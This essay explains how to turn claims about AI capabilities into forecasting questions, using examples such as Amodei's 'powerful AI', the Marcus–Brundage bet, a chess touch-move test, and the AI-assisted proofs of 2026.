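# Turning claims about AI capabilities into forecasting questions with deadlines: novel theorems, multi-day planning and long fiction

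## What makes a claim about AI progress a forecasting question

A forecasting question about artificial intelligence (AI) asks whether, or when, an AI system will reach a stated achievement, called a milestone. Its author writes down the conditions for judging the answer, called the resolution criteria, before anyone knows the outcome. People answer with probabilities, which others can score once the outcome is known. Most public claims about the speed of AI progress lack resolution criteria. Operationalising such a claim means replacing it with a test that different people would judge the same way.

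The October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes what he calls "powerful AI". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could "prove unsolved mathematical theorems, write extremely good novels" and build difficult software from scratch. It could also take on "tasks that take hours, days, or weeks to complete" and do them alone, as a good employee would. Amodei thought this could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer.

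By December 2026 two people who followed the same news could still disagree about each part of that claim, including the part about theorems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited the machine, Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) credited Alpöge, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) credited both. Alpöge describes steering the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the proof won't satisfy anyone who reads Amodei as promising proofs without a human guide. Even so, proving new theorems is the easiest of the three abilities to grant.

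Claims about novels are harder to judge. "AI is not good at writing a book," writes Bransford (2026) in *If you think AI can write your book*, a post about the machine-made manuscripts now reaching agents and editors. Coral Hart's sales are little evidence that AI can write "extremely good" novels. She used chatbots to produce 200 romances in a year and reportedly sold some 50,000 copies, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, but that is about 250 copies a title. Literary prizes seem like better evidence, unless the authorship is disputed. Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* had won several French prizes when an anonymous account ran parts of it through an AI detector and declared it almost entirely machine-written, as Thomas (2026) recounts in *Did AI write the French book of the year?* Orélien and his publisher deny it, but he lost his place on the Goncourt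 long list, according to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026). The prizes would be good evidence for Amodei's claim if the accusation were true, but nobody has established that it is.

Amodei did not say whether tasks that take days are measured by the AI's working time or a human's, and an AI may finish in an hour what would take a person a week. The evaluation group METR uses the human's working time, and its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. In a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work with 50% reliability. Later models have much longer time horizons. But a model that fails half the time at a given length is not obviously doing the work "in the way a smart employee would", and Amodei's description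 does not include a success rate.

The date is looser still. "As early as 2026", with a much longer wait also possible, is consistent with arrival in 2026 and with arrival in 2040. Anthropic went further in March 2025, when a blog post about its advice to the White House used the words "we expect" of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The advice itself was more guarded, and said only that such AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to pin this down. Its author would count the prediction as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AIs obviously cannot automate any of the following:

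- virtually all AI research and development;
- the remote part of scientific research at most companies and labs;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same Anthropic statement a much weaker reading, in which AIs will do what a Nobel winner could do in hours, days or maybe weeks. That excludes the discoveries that win Nobel Prizes. Both readings are careful, but they would produce different questions. Redwood's test doesn't mention theorems or novels.

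### The parts of a question

A claim about AI progress becomes a forecasting question when it specifies the event, the threshold it must reach, the deadline, the evidence that will count, and the resolver, meaning the person, panel or source that decides. The question can fail if any one of these is missing or unclear. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, so "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these events are months apart.

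A private bet has all five parts. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published its terms as *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* The terms list ten tasks. One is to write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement. Another is to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a symbolic form that software can verify.

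| Part | Amodei | Marcus and Brundage |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI can prove theorems, write novels and work alone for long periods | AI systems can perform tasks from a list of ten, without a separate system for each |
| Threshold | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Eight tasks of the ten |
| Deadline | None; 2026 is the early end | End of 2027 |
| Evidence | Unstated | Whatever the judges choose to consult |
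| Resolver | None | A panel of judges acceptable to both men |

Some of the bet's terms are still hard to judge. Nobody can measure "Pulitzer-calibre", so the judges must decide what qualifies, and the terms give them broad discretion and perhaps months to do so. A task also counts if it is feasible at modest cost, which the two men put at roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. An AI could therefore pass a task that no company had attempted, and the judges would have to decide whether an attempt would have succeeded. Redwood Research points out that if companies keep their strongest models in-house, outsiders may learn only later whether a milestone was reached before its deadline.

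### Deadlines, dates and scores

The answer to a deadline question is the probability that something will happen by a fixed date. In *AI and Its Consequences*, for example, Khoja gives an 85% chance that a frontier system will score over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the end of August 2026. A date question asks when something will happen, so its answer is a spread of possible dates.

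With some care, a probability question and a date question can be converted into each other. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel for the probability that, before 2100, most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who gave exactly those answers would put the overall chance at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). Their overall chance would therefore reach 50% between 2050 and 2065, later than the 2050 that would appear in a headline.

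Once a deadline question has resolved, the usual measure of the forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better. Redwood Research supposes that Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI meant a probability of about 50%, while Redwood's own is 6%. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, Anthropic scores 0.5² = 0.25 and Redwood scores 0.06² = 0.0036. If it does, Anthropic again scores 0.25 and Redwood scores (0.06 − 1)² = 0.8836. Redwood's more confident forecast therefore does better by about 0.25 if powerful AI misses the deadline, and worse by about 0.63 if it meets it.

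The squaring also makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *b* but reports *p*. The score to expect is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *b*. The second term is luck, which can outweigh the first term on a single question, so it takes many resolved questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Redwood warns against reading much into one failed prediction made at 50%.

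### Who asks and who answers

Expert surveys are the most familiar source. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Its second round, *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

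Superforecasters are people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The name dates from contests that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run in the early 2010s, mostly on world politics and economics. They qualify by their scores, not their knowledge of AI, so researchers like to compare them with specialists. The Institute did this in a 2022 tournament of 169 people, and its later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the near-term questions.

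Tournaments reward accuracy, whereas many surveys only collect opinions. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, resembles a tournament. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* allow anyone to propose a question, which volunteer moderators review and only the site's administrators may resolve. On prediction markets, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a running estimate of the event's probability. Traders use play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi.

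The odds in a private bet serve a similar purpose. Marcus stands to give $2,000 if he loses and Brundage $20,000, so Brundage breaks even only if his probability of winning is 10/11, or about 91%. These odds are more a show of confidence than a price, since both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, and the outcome affects only the choice of charity. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage only a 17% chance of winning.

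AI systems now answer forecasting questions too. In July 2026 the Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on its own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the comparison measured human performance only as it stood in 2024. That is a fair objection to the word "parity", but it isn't a reason to leave out AI forecasts.

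### Specific milestones or "AGI"

A forecaster could avoid most of this drafting by asking when AGI will arrive, as one Manifold market nearly did. Based on an earlier remark of Amodei's, it asked whether an AGI as smart as a "generally educated human" would exist by the end of 2025, with a week-long poll to settle the question. The price was 57% in February 2025, when one trader was already warning that the poll would be contentious, and 7% by December. Some of that fall must reflect what AI had and had not done over the year. Some may reflect traders' guesses about how other people would use the word "AGI", and the price alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

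*Best practices for question writing*, a guide for technical forecasters, gives "AGI" as its first example of an ambiguous term, and Amodei calls it imprecise. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, Ajeya Cotra described a dispute over whether Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". She thought it did not, since it could not yet run a profitable vending machine, but she found the argument uninteresting because the term "practically begs to be watered down".

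One stricter definition, which the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel, requires an AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody will run that test across every occupation, so in practice the answer depends on what most of the panel come to believe.

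Different abilities also arrive at different times. At the end of 2026, the part of Amodei's claim about theorems is close to settled, but the part about writing novels is far from settled, and a single date for AGI would hide that difference. Narrow milestones also resolve sooner. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic made almost no predictions that would resolve before powerful AI arrives, when people could still use the results to change their plans.

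A specific milestone can seem clear when it is proposed but become ambiguous as it gets closer. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100. Towards the end of 2021 nobody could say what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and the parties needed an arbiter. Marcus and Brundage had to amend their mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to its structure. They replaced "arbitrary" proofs with 20 papers from different areas, all resting on results already in formal libraries, and required success on all 20. Cotra's replacement for AGI is an AI population that could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Even with a milestone this stark, she expects a period when no one is sure whether such a population exists.

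Precision can also make a question depend on an unimportant detail. Whether AI will replace 99% of remote jobs, for example, depends on the last one per cent, which may stay with humans for legal reasons unrelated to ability. Forecasters then spend their effort on that detail and still have to work out how the answer bears on what they wanted to know.

These are real drawbacks, but disputes over narrow milestones are at least small enough to fix when drafting the question. The dispute over who proved the Riemann hypothesis is about human help. In 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. Under that wording, it hardly matters how credit is divided between the AI and the humans. No similar phrase would fix a question about AGI.

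## Writing the resolution criteria

To turn a claim such as "AI will soon be able to referee a chess game" into a forecasting question, an author has to make a series of choices. It helps to make them in this order:

1. Name the ability of interest.
2. Choose an observable event that would demonstrate it.
3. Set the threshold that the event must reach.
4. Say which AI systems count and how much human help they may have.
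5. Name the evidence.
6. Name the resolver, and a fallback in case the resolver or the evidence fails.
7. Set the date.
8. Search for cheap ways to satisfy the wording, and for real successes that the wording would miss.

The search for loopholes often sends the author back to choose a different event or threshold.

A first draft of the chess question might only add a deadline: "Will AI be able to referee a chess game by the end of 2027?" Chess websites already reject illegal moves and run the clocks, so one reader could answer yes today. A tournament arbiter also settles arguments between players and watches for cheating, so another reader might expect it to take decades.

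### Choosing the event

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, have long used the clairvoyance test to check drafts like this. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) tells interviewers to imagine a clairvoyant who knows every future fact. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it with a single number, without first asking what the interviewer meant. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask about the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. The manual's improved version, the closing price of 10,000 bushels of wheat in Chicago on 30 June 1980, still omits the kind of wheat.

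Metaculus recommends the same test to its question writers and credits it to Tetlock. The site lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that don't easily pass, because there is no settled way to tell one type of AI goal from another.

The clairvoyance test checks only a question's wording, so a question can pass and still be impossible to resolve. For example, a clairvoyant would know how many chess players will break a given rule in 2027, but no one else will ever find out. Writing the criteria therefore requires separate steps for choosing the evidence and the resolver.

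In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) made a forecast about a part of refereeing that people can observe. They gave a 40% chance that, by the end of 2026, an AI watching video of a game could tell when a player had broken the touch-move rule, which requires a player who deliberately touches a piece to move it if a legal move is available. A second draft of the question can use the same event: "By 31 December 2027, will an AI system be able to detect touch-move violations from video of a chess game?" Readers would now agree on what the AI has to do, but they could still disagree about how reliably it has to do it and whose judgment to accept.

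### Precision and relevance

The second draft covers only a small part of an arbiter's job, since an AI could spot every touched piece and still be useless at settling a dispute between players. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve quickly and objectively may have little to do with what people want to know, while clearly relevant ones may take decades to resolve.

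Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and prefers to ask for the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. The replacement is much easier to resolve. But a freedom score could fall a long way without anything most people would call collapse, so someone worried about collapse wouldn't learn much from the forecast.

Precision involves this trade-off when no single measurement corresponds to the ability and the author has to use a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for it. The wheat question doesn't have this problem, since naming the exchange and the date makes it clearer without losing any of its meaning.

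A proxy can also fail on a question whose meaning is clear to everyone. Rethink Priorities describes a Tradesports contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to comment, citing national security, so Tradesports settled the contract as a no. Traders who had correctly predicted the launch lost money. The contract's price was still a forecast of the launch, because traders had not expected the department's silence. If they had, the price would have been a forecast of whether the department would confirm a launch.

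One remedy is to ask several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Metaculus suggests splitting "Will the US decline as a world power?" into questions about its rank by GDP, the dollar's place among reserve currencies and the size of the public debt. Karger and colleagues want each question in the cluster to correlate strongly with the outcome of interest and weakly with the other questions, so that each adds information. However, forecasters may skip many of the questions or care less about them.

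Karger and colleagues also propose a way to compare candidate events before any of them resolves. Let *X* be the distant outcome of interest and *A* the candidate event. Forecasters estimate the probability of *X* if *A* happens and if it does not, and the "evidence ratio" is

|mean *p*(*X* given *A*) − mean *p*(*X* given not *A*)| ÷ (*ε* + average standard deviation).

The standard deviation measures how much forecasters disagree within each case, and *ε* keeps the denominator above zero. In the paper's invented example, *X* is world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. Forecasters give *X* a 45% chance if AI scores over 70% on a programming benchmark by 2030 and a 10% chance otherwise, so the numerator is 0.35. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio would be about 3.5. The forecast for *X* is 15% whether or not the Boston Red Sox win baseball's World Series, so that question scores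 zero. Because the ratio measures what forecasters believe about the connection, a popular but mistaken theory could score well.

### Thresholds, systems and human help

Ren and Khoja require their chess system to be about as reliable as a careful human who knows the rules. It should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give a reasonable justification in more than 90% of the cases that humans find ambiguous. Testers, or the public, must also have had ample opportunity to look for real games that it misjudges.

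These criteria are unusually thoughtful, but they have gaps. They set no numerical limit on false alarms. A system that objected to every touched piece would never miss a violation, and only the general comparison with a careful human rules it out. The criteria also don't fix the sample size, and a 1% limit is hard to apply without one. Suppose the test has 300 clips of violations and the system may not miss any. A system that misses 1% of violations in the long run would pass about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, which seems suitably strict. But a system that misses only 0.5% would pass just 22% of the time. If the author allows three misses, that better system passes 93% of the time, but one that misses 2% also passes about 15% of the time. The author has to decide whether it is worse to fail a good system or pass a bad one, and forecasters need to know which rule applies.

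The question writer must also decide which systems count. In Ren and Khoja's question about AI generating a full-length film, an unreleased system counts if someone confirms that it exists, but in their question about AI outperforming most mathematicians, only public tools count. Limiting a question to public systems makes it easier to check, but then a company's decision not to release a model can determine the answer.

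Resolution criteria also need to limit human help and cost. Ren and Khoja allow no human intervention in the creative process for one question about video games, but allow feedback and broad suggestions for a later and more ambitious game. Without a limit on cost, an AI might count as able to do something at a price no one would pay. Another of their questions caps the computing cost at $100,000 per attempt.

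### Choosing the evidence and the resolver

Most questions rely on one of four kinds of resolver.

| Resolver | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Anyone can check it, often in minutes | The publisher stops, changes its method or stays silent |
| Benchmark | A fixed test yields a number | Answers leak into training data, or the score does not carry over to real work |
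| Named judge | Can apply the question's purpose to a case nobody foresaw | May be unavailable, unpredictable or have a stake in the answer |
| Panel | One person's quirks count for less | Takes time to organise, and members may share a mistake |

An author who uses a public record should decide whether the question is about the source or the fact it reports. In Metaculus's examples, the World Health Organization's announcement that a pandemic has ended is itself the event, while NASA's report on whether 2021 was the hottest year on record is only a means of finding out. Metaculus assumes that an author wants the fact unless the question stresses otherwise, and it asks for fallback sources. Under that rule, other evidence of the North Korean launch could have settled the missile contract. Metaculus also warns against questions that depend on someone using particular words, such as a losing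 candidate conceding, because people under pressure choose vague ones. A question about whether a company will announce "AGI" would have the same weakness.

People sometimes tamper with the record used to resolve a question when money is at stake. Polymarket traders once bet on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, measured by the change in his account's total. Someone tipped him on a live stream to delete tweets. At least one trader made $30,000 and another lost $15,000, according to an account that Rethink Priorities quotes.

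Benchmark results are harder to dispute, but they are also easier to misread. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a December 2023 list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, includes many benchmark questions but warns that GPT-4's scores would not be a meaningful test of its intelligence if the test questions were in its training data. Forecasters can also agree about future scores but disagree about what they imply, and a benchmark question won't settle that disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect scores to rise quickly but still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

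Criteria that depend on quality often need a judge. For two of their questions about mathematics, Ren and Khoja name Daniel Litt as the judge, whose objection had changed the terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet. A judge can reject an entry that technically meets the criteria but misses their purpose. But if the judge is hard to predict, forecasters must guess at one person's opinions, and Rethink Priorities expects cautious forecasters to stay away. A corrupt judge could also trade on the verdict in advance. Even an honest judge may be unsure. The arbiter of the 2016 bet on cultured meat was not certain afterwards that the decision was correct.

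Panel resolution, also called intersubjective resolution, settles a question according to what a named group of people later say. *AI safety forecasting questions* uses the best estimate of a "resolution council" to settle many of its questions, including how much computing went into the largest training run. This works when the council can find out more than the forecasters could. *AI safety forecasting questions* notes that on some questions, such as how much extinction risk comes from training a far larger model, a council would not necessarily know more than anyone else.

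Karger and colleagues get an answer sooner by using other forecasters as a kind of panel. They assign accurate forecasters at random to separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median forecast. The teams get feedback within days, even on events decades away. Karger and colleagues call this a silver standard because a shared misconception can make the teams agree. The organisers also have to prevent collusion and lazy guessing.

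The choice of method often depends on how much work it takes to resolve the question. Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so an author who wants a panel may have to organise it and publish its verdict. A sensible compromise is to rely on a record or a test and use a panel only if that fails. Metaculus' *Question Template* allows this, with separate entries for primary and secondary sources.

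### The date and the search for loopholes

The deadline should be an absolute date with a time zone, because "this century" or "within ten years" will confuse someone who reads the question later. Companies may report a milestone late, so the question writer should also say how long after the deadline evidence can appear and still count.

The search for loopholes belongs before the question opens, since Metaculus strongly discourages changes once people have made forecasts. Polymarket has paid bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who find a flaw in its criteria. For the second chess draft, a critic might propose a chessboard with sensors in the pieces, a human who quietly checks the verdicts, or a company that picks its own clips. Each would satisfy the draft without the ability. In the other direction, a good system might exist that nobody has bothered to test. A third draft tries to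 deal with all of these:

> Will an AI system detect touch-move violations from video by 31 December 2027 (UTC)? The purpose is to learn whether AI can see and interpret what players do at the board. The test uses 600 unpublished clips. Three tournament arbiters must agree beforehand that 300 of them show a blatant violation and 300 show none. Players may stage the violations. A system passes if it makes at most three mistakes in each half. It may be public or private, but it must work from ordinary video alone, no human may review its verdicts, and its makers may not choose the clips. The question resolves yes if someone publishes a passing result by 31 March 2028 for a system that existed by the deadline. A named arbiter, or a named substitute if the arbiter is unavailable, decides whether a report qualifies. If nobody has published a valid test of any system, a panel of three named arbiters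 decides. It answers yes only if at least two members put the chance that an existing system would have passed at 95% or more. Otherwise the question resolves no.

The third draft replaces "be able to" with a test, and limits false alarms as strictly as misses. It names the people who decide and states the question's purpose. *Systematizing Epistemics* recommends a statement of intent because some ambiguity is inevitable, and intent should then guide the resolution. The title no longer mentions refereeing. Metaculus advises that a headline should match the criteria exactly, and a mismatch can be expensive. One reader of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* cites a Kalshi market about debt in which many traders lost real money.

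The draft makes some compromises, though. Staged violations may be easier to spot than real ones, but 300 real ones would be hard to collect. The draft also excludes ambiguous touches, which Ren and Khoja included, although a human arbiter is most useful for those. And if nobody runs the test, the panel has to judge how it would have turned out. An author who wants to avoid that could follow Staël von Holstein and Matheson, who advise splitting a quantity when it depends on another uncertain event. The author would then write one question about whether anyone will run the test and another about the result if someone does.

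### What the 2019 projects built

The 95% clause follows a technique from 2019, when Parallel, a small company, published three tools for people who write forecasting questions about AI. Its team had found that a single question could take many hours to write and test, and that forecasting projects were repeating each other's work.

The first tool was *Dictionary* (Lagerros and Goldhaber, 2019), which gave standard meanings for terms that recur in AI questions. Lagerros and Goldhaber developed it with users of Metaculus AI and funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It defines a job as "automatable", for example, if a machine can outperform the median employee with up to six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. As of 2019, this included lift operators but not ambulance drivers or epidemiologists. Question writers could cite a numbered version,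 so that later revisions would not alter their questions, and mark any word they used in a different sense.

The definition of "automatable" is precise, but a reader who saw only the word would probably not guess that it allows a machine to cost 10,000 times as much as the worker. The broadest terms, such as "AGI", still have no settled definition. Parallel's *Open Problems* considers giving "AGI" several numbered definitions or choosing one. Numbered definitions would at least show forecasters that they were answering different questions.

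Parallel's second tool, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, was a group of volunteers with technical expertise who would resolve questions that couldn't be settled from public records, including questions about what someone could have built. Suppose a forecaster had predicted in 2000 that by 2020 an AI would reach superhuman play at the board game Othello by learning only from games against itself. The technology arrived, but nobody bothered to build the Othello player, so the prediction would be wrong if read literally. The council could instead decide whether it was more than 95% confident that an attempt would have succeeded. It could also compare results when researchers moved from one benchmark to another, rule on disputed terms such as "hard-coded knowledge", or report how promising a line of research looked. In that last case, forecasters would be predicting the council's opinion,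 which Parallel thought would work only if the evaluators were carefully chosen.

The third tool was a database of 76 questions, each with an estimate of its robustness. One robust question was whether a neural network would score 70% on a high-school mathematics exam by 2021. It would resolve yes if there was a credible report of such a score, if the council judged that a competent lab could very probably achieve one, or if there was an equally impressive result on another test.

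According to the database, most earlier public attempts at AI questions had serious faults, as did many of its own questions. Some had loopholes. "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" would resolve yes if the US government took over General Motors to save its car business, because the company had a self-driving research division. A less obvious fault was that the answer could depend mostly on something irrelevant. The forecast for a question about superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds depended mostly on whether anyone with money would take an interest, although the question seemed to be about AI's grasp of physics. Few people were entering the annual competition, and performance had even declined. Other questions, such as whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2021, had useless thresholds. A question about the end of the world encourages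 the lowest possible forecast, because no one would survive to be rewarded for a high one.

If a question resolves on the best score that any system achieves, the winner is more likely to be a system that fits the test unusually well, so its score will tend to overstate progress on the underlying ability.

### Questions written by language models

Language models can now do much of this drafting. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolved them the following January. The system uses language-model agents that can search the web.

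The researchers started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, plus a revenue forecast for each company in the S&P 500. One agent read each text and proposed between one and seven rough questions, 14,073 in all, and another added resolution criteria. Further agents then rated every question on its quality, its ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three passed, and about one in nine remained after duplicates were removed. The design relies on bad questions being easier to recognise than good ones are to write. The agents needed web search from the first step, because without it models invented sources and wrote questions about events that had already been postponed.

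Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 cast a further vote on those. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled five. Annulling a question means cancelling it without scoring it because its criteria cannot be applied fairly.

An expert then checked 100 of these resolutions by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each, and found four errors. Two answers were simply wrong, and two questions should have been annulled. The expert would have annulled three in total. From these counts Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9% for the resolver and an annulment rate of 3.9% for the questions. (They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample, so three in 100 becomes four in 102.)

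Bosse and colleagues compare the 3.9% favourably with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus, but the evidence for this is weak. Their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Their questions also had to resolve within about eleven weeks, whereas many on Metaculus stay open for years, long enough for sources to disappear and terms to change meaning. A separate group of expert forecasters judged the questions less favourably. They accepted 112 of 149, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

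The questions distinguished better forecasters from worse ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Someone who gave every question a 29% chance, roughly the share that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.21.

None of this shows that the system could write good questions about AI milestones. Its topics were mostly regulation, diplomacy, markets and court cases, and Bosse and colleagues list AI development as an area for future work. Resolving a question that depends on a touch-move test or a judgement of literary quality would also require evidence that no agent can look up.

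The agents struggled even with ordinary records when these involved search forms, pages that load data only after a click, or long PDFs. Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept a search result without checking whether the criteria allowed that source, and on its own it would have annulled no questions. When a question depended on what a government page had listed between two dates, Gemini looked at the current page and a "last updated" note. Opus 4.5 either recognised that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies from the right period.

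The hardest cases required an agent to establish that something obscure had not happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, but a tender for an undersea cable might not be, so a search that finds no tender proves very little. Questions about whether any AI system has reached a milestone pose the same difficulty, so the third chess draft requires a published report.

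## Questions about novel theorems

"Will an AI generate a novel theorem?" looks easy to judge, since mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is correct. Taken literally, though, any computer that adds two numbers nobody has added before has done it. The phrase leaves open five choices that the author of a useful question has to make:

- whether the result must be new to everyone or only new to the AI;
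- how important it must be;
- whether the AI or a person chooses the statement;
- how much people may help with the proof;
- what counts as proof.

In autumn 2026 three sets of results appeared within eleven weeks, and words that older questions had left vague suddenly mattered.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Six were still open in the summer of 2026. On 8 September mathematicians at OpenAI announced an answer to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents under their direction, running on an unreleased model, found that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations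 stop making sense.

The agents worked for about 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the argument into a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The external force applied to the fluid in OpenAI's proof does not seem to disqualify it. Clay's official description lists four statements, labelled A to D, and proving any one of them settles the problem. OpenAI proved C and D, both of which allow a smooth applied force. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize, which The Next Web took as a sign of doubt about the force, but we can only guess at OpenAI's reasons.

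On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Most took about three hours of ordinary computing each. One exception concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width.

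Six weeks later Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis itself, along with its generalisation to a wider family of functions. Alpöge's release on 20 November consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks on university computers. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that two separate checking programs found no errors.

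### New to whom, and whose statement

A problem is sometimes listed as open only because the list's keeper missed a paper that solved it. Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of those years earlier. An AI that finds a forgotten proof has done something useful, but it hasn't proved a new theorem. A forecasting question can exclude rediscovered proofs by requiring that no proof was public before the AI's, and by allowing a few months for someone to find an earlier one.

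A formal proof is not evidence that a theorem is new. Claude agents took eleven days to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people first proved in the 1990s. Along the way they proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Some of those were probably new, in the sense that nobody had written them down before. A question that required only "a novel theorem" could therefore resolve yes because of a minor step in the proof of an old result.

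Unpublished work is harder to account for. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had pursued ideas from his unpublished work with Alpöge on a related fluid problem. OpenAI denied doing so and later credited both men with concurrent work on that problem. Outsiders can't inspect everything that went into a company's model, so no resolver could apply a rule against using unpublished human ideas. It is better to define novelty by the public record.

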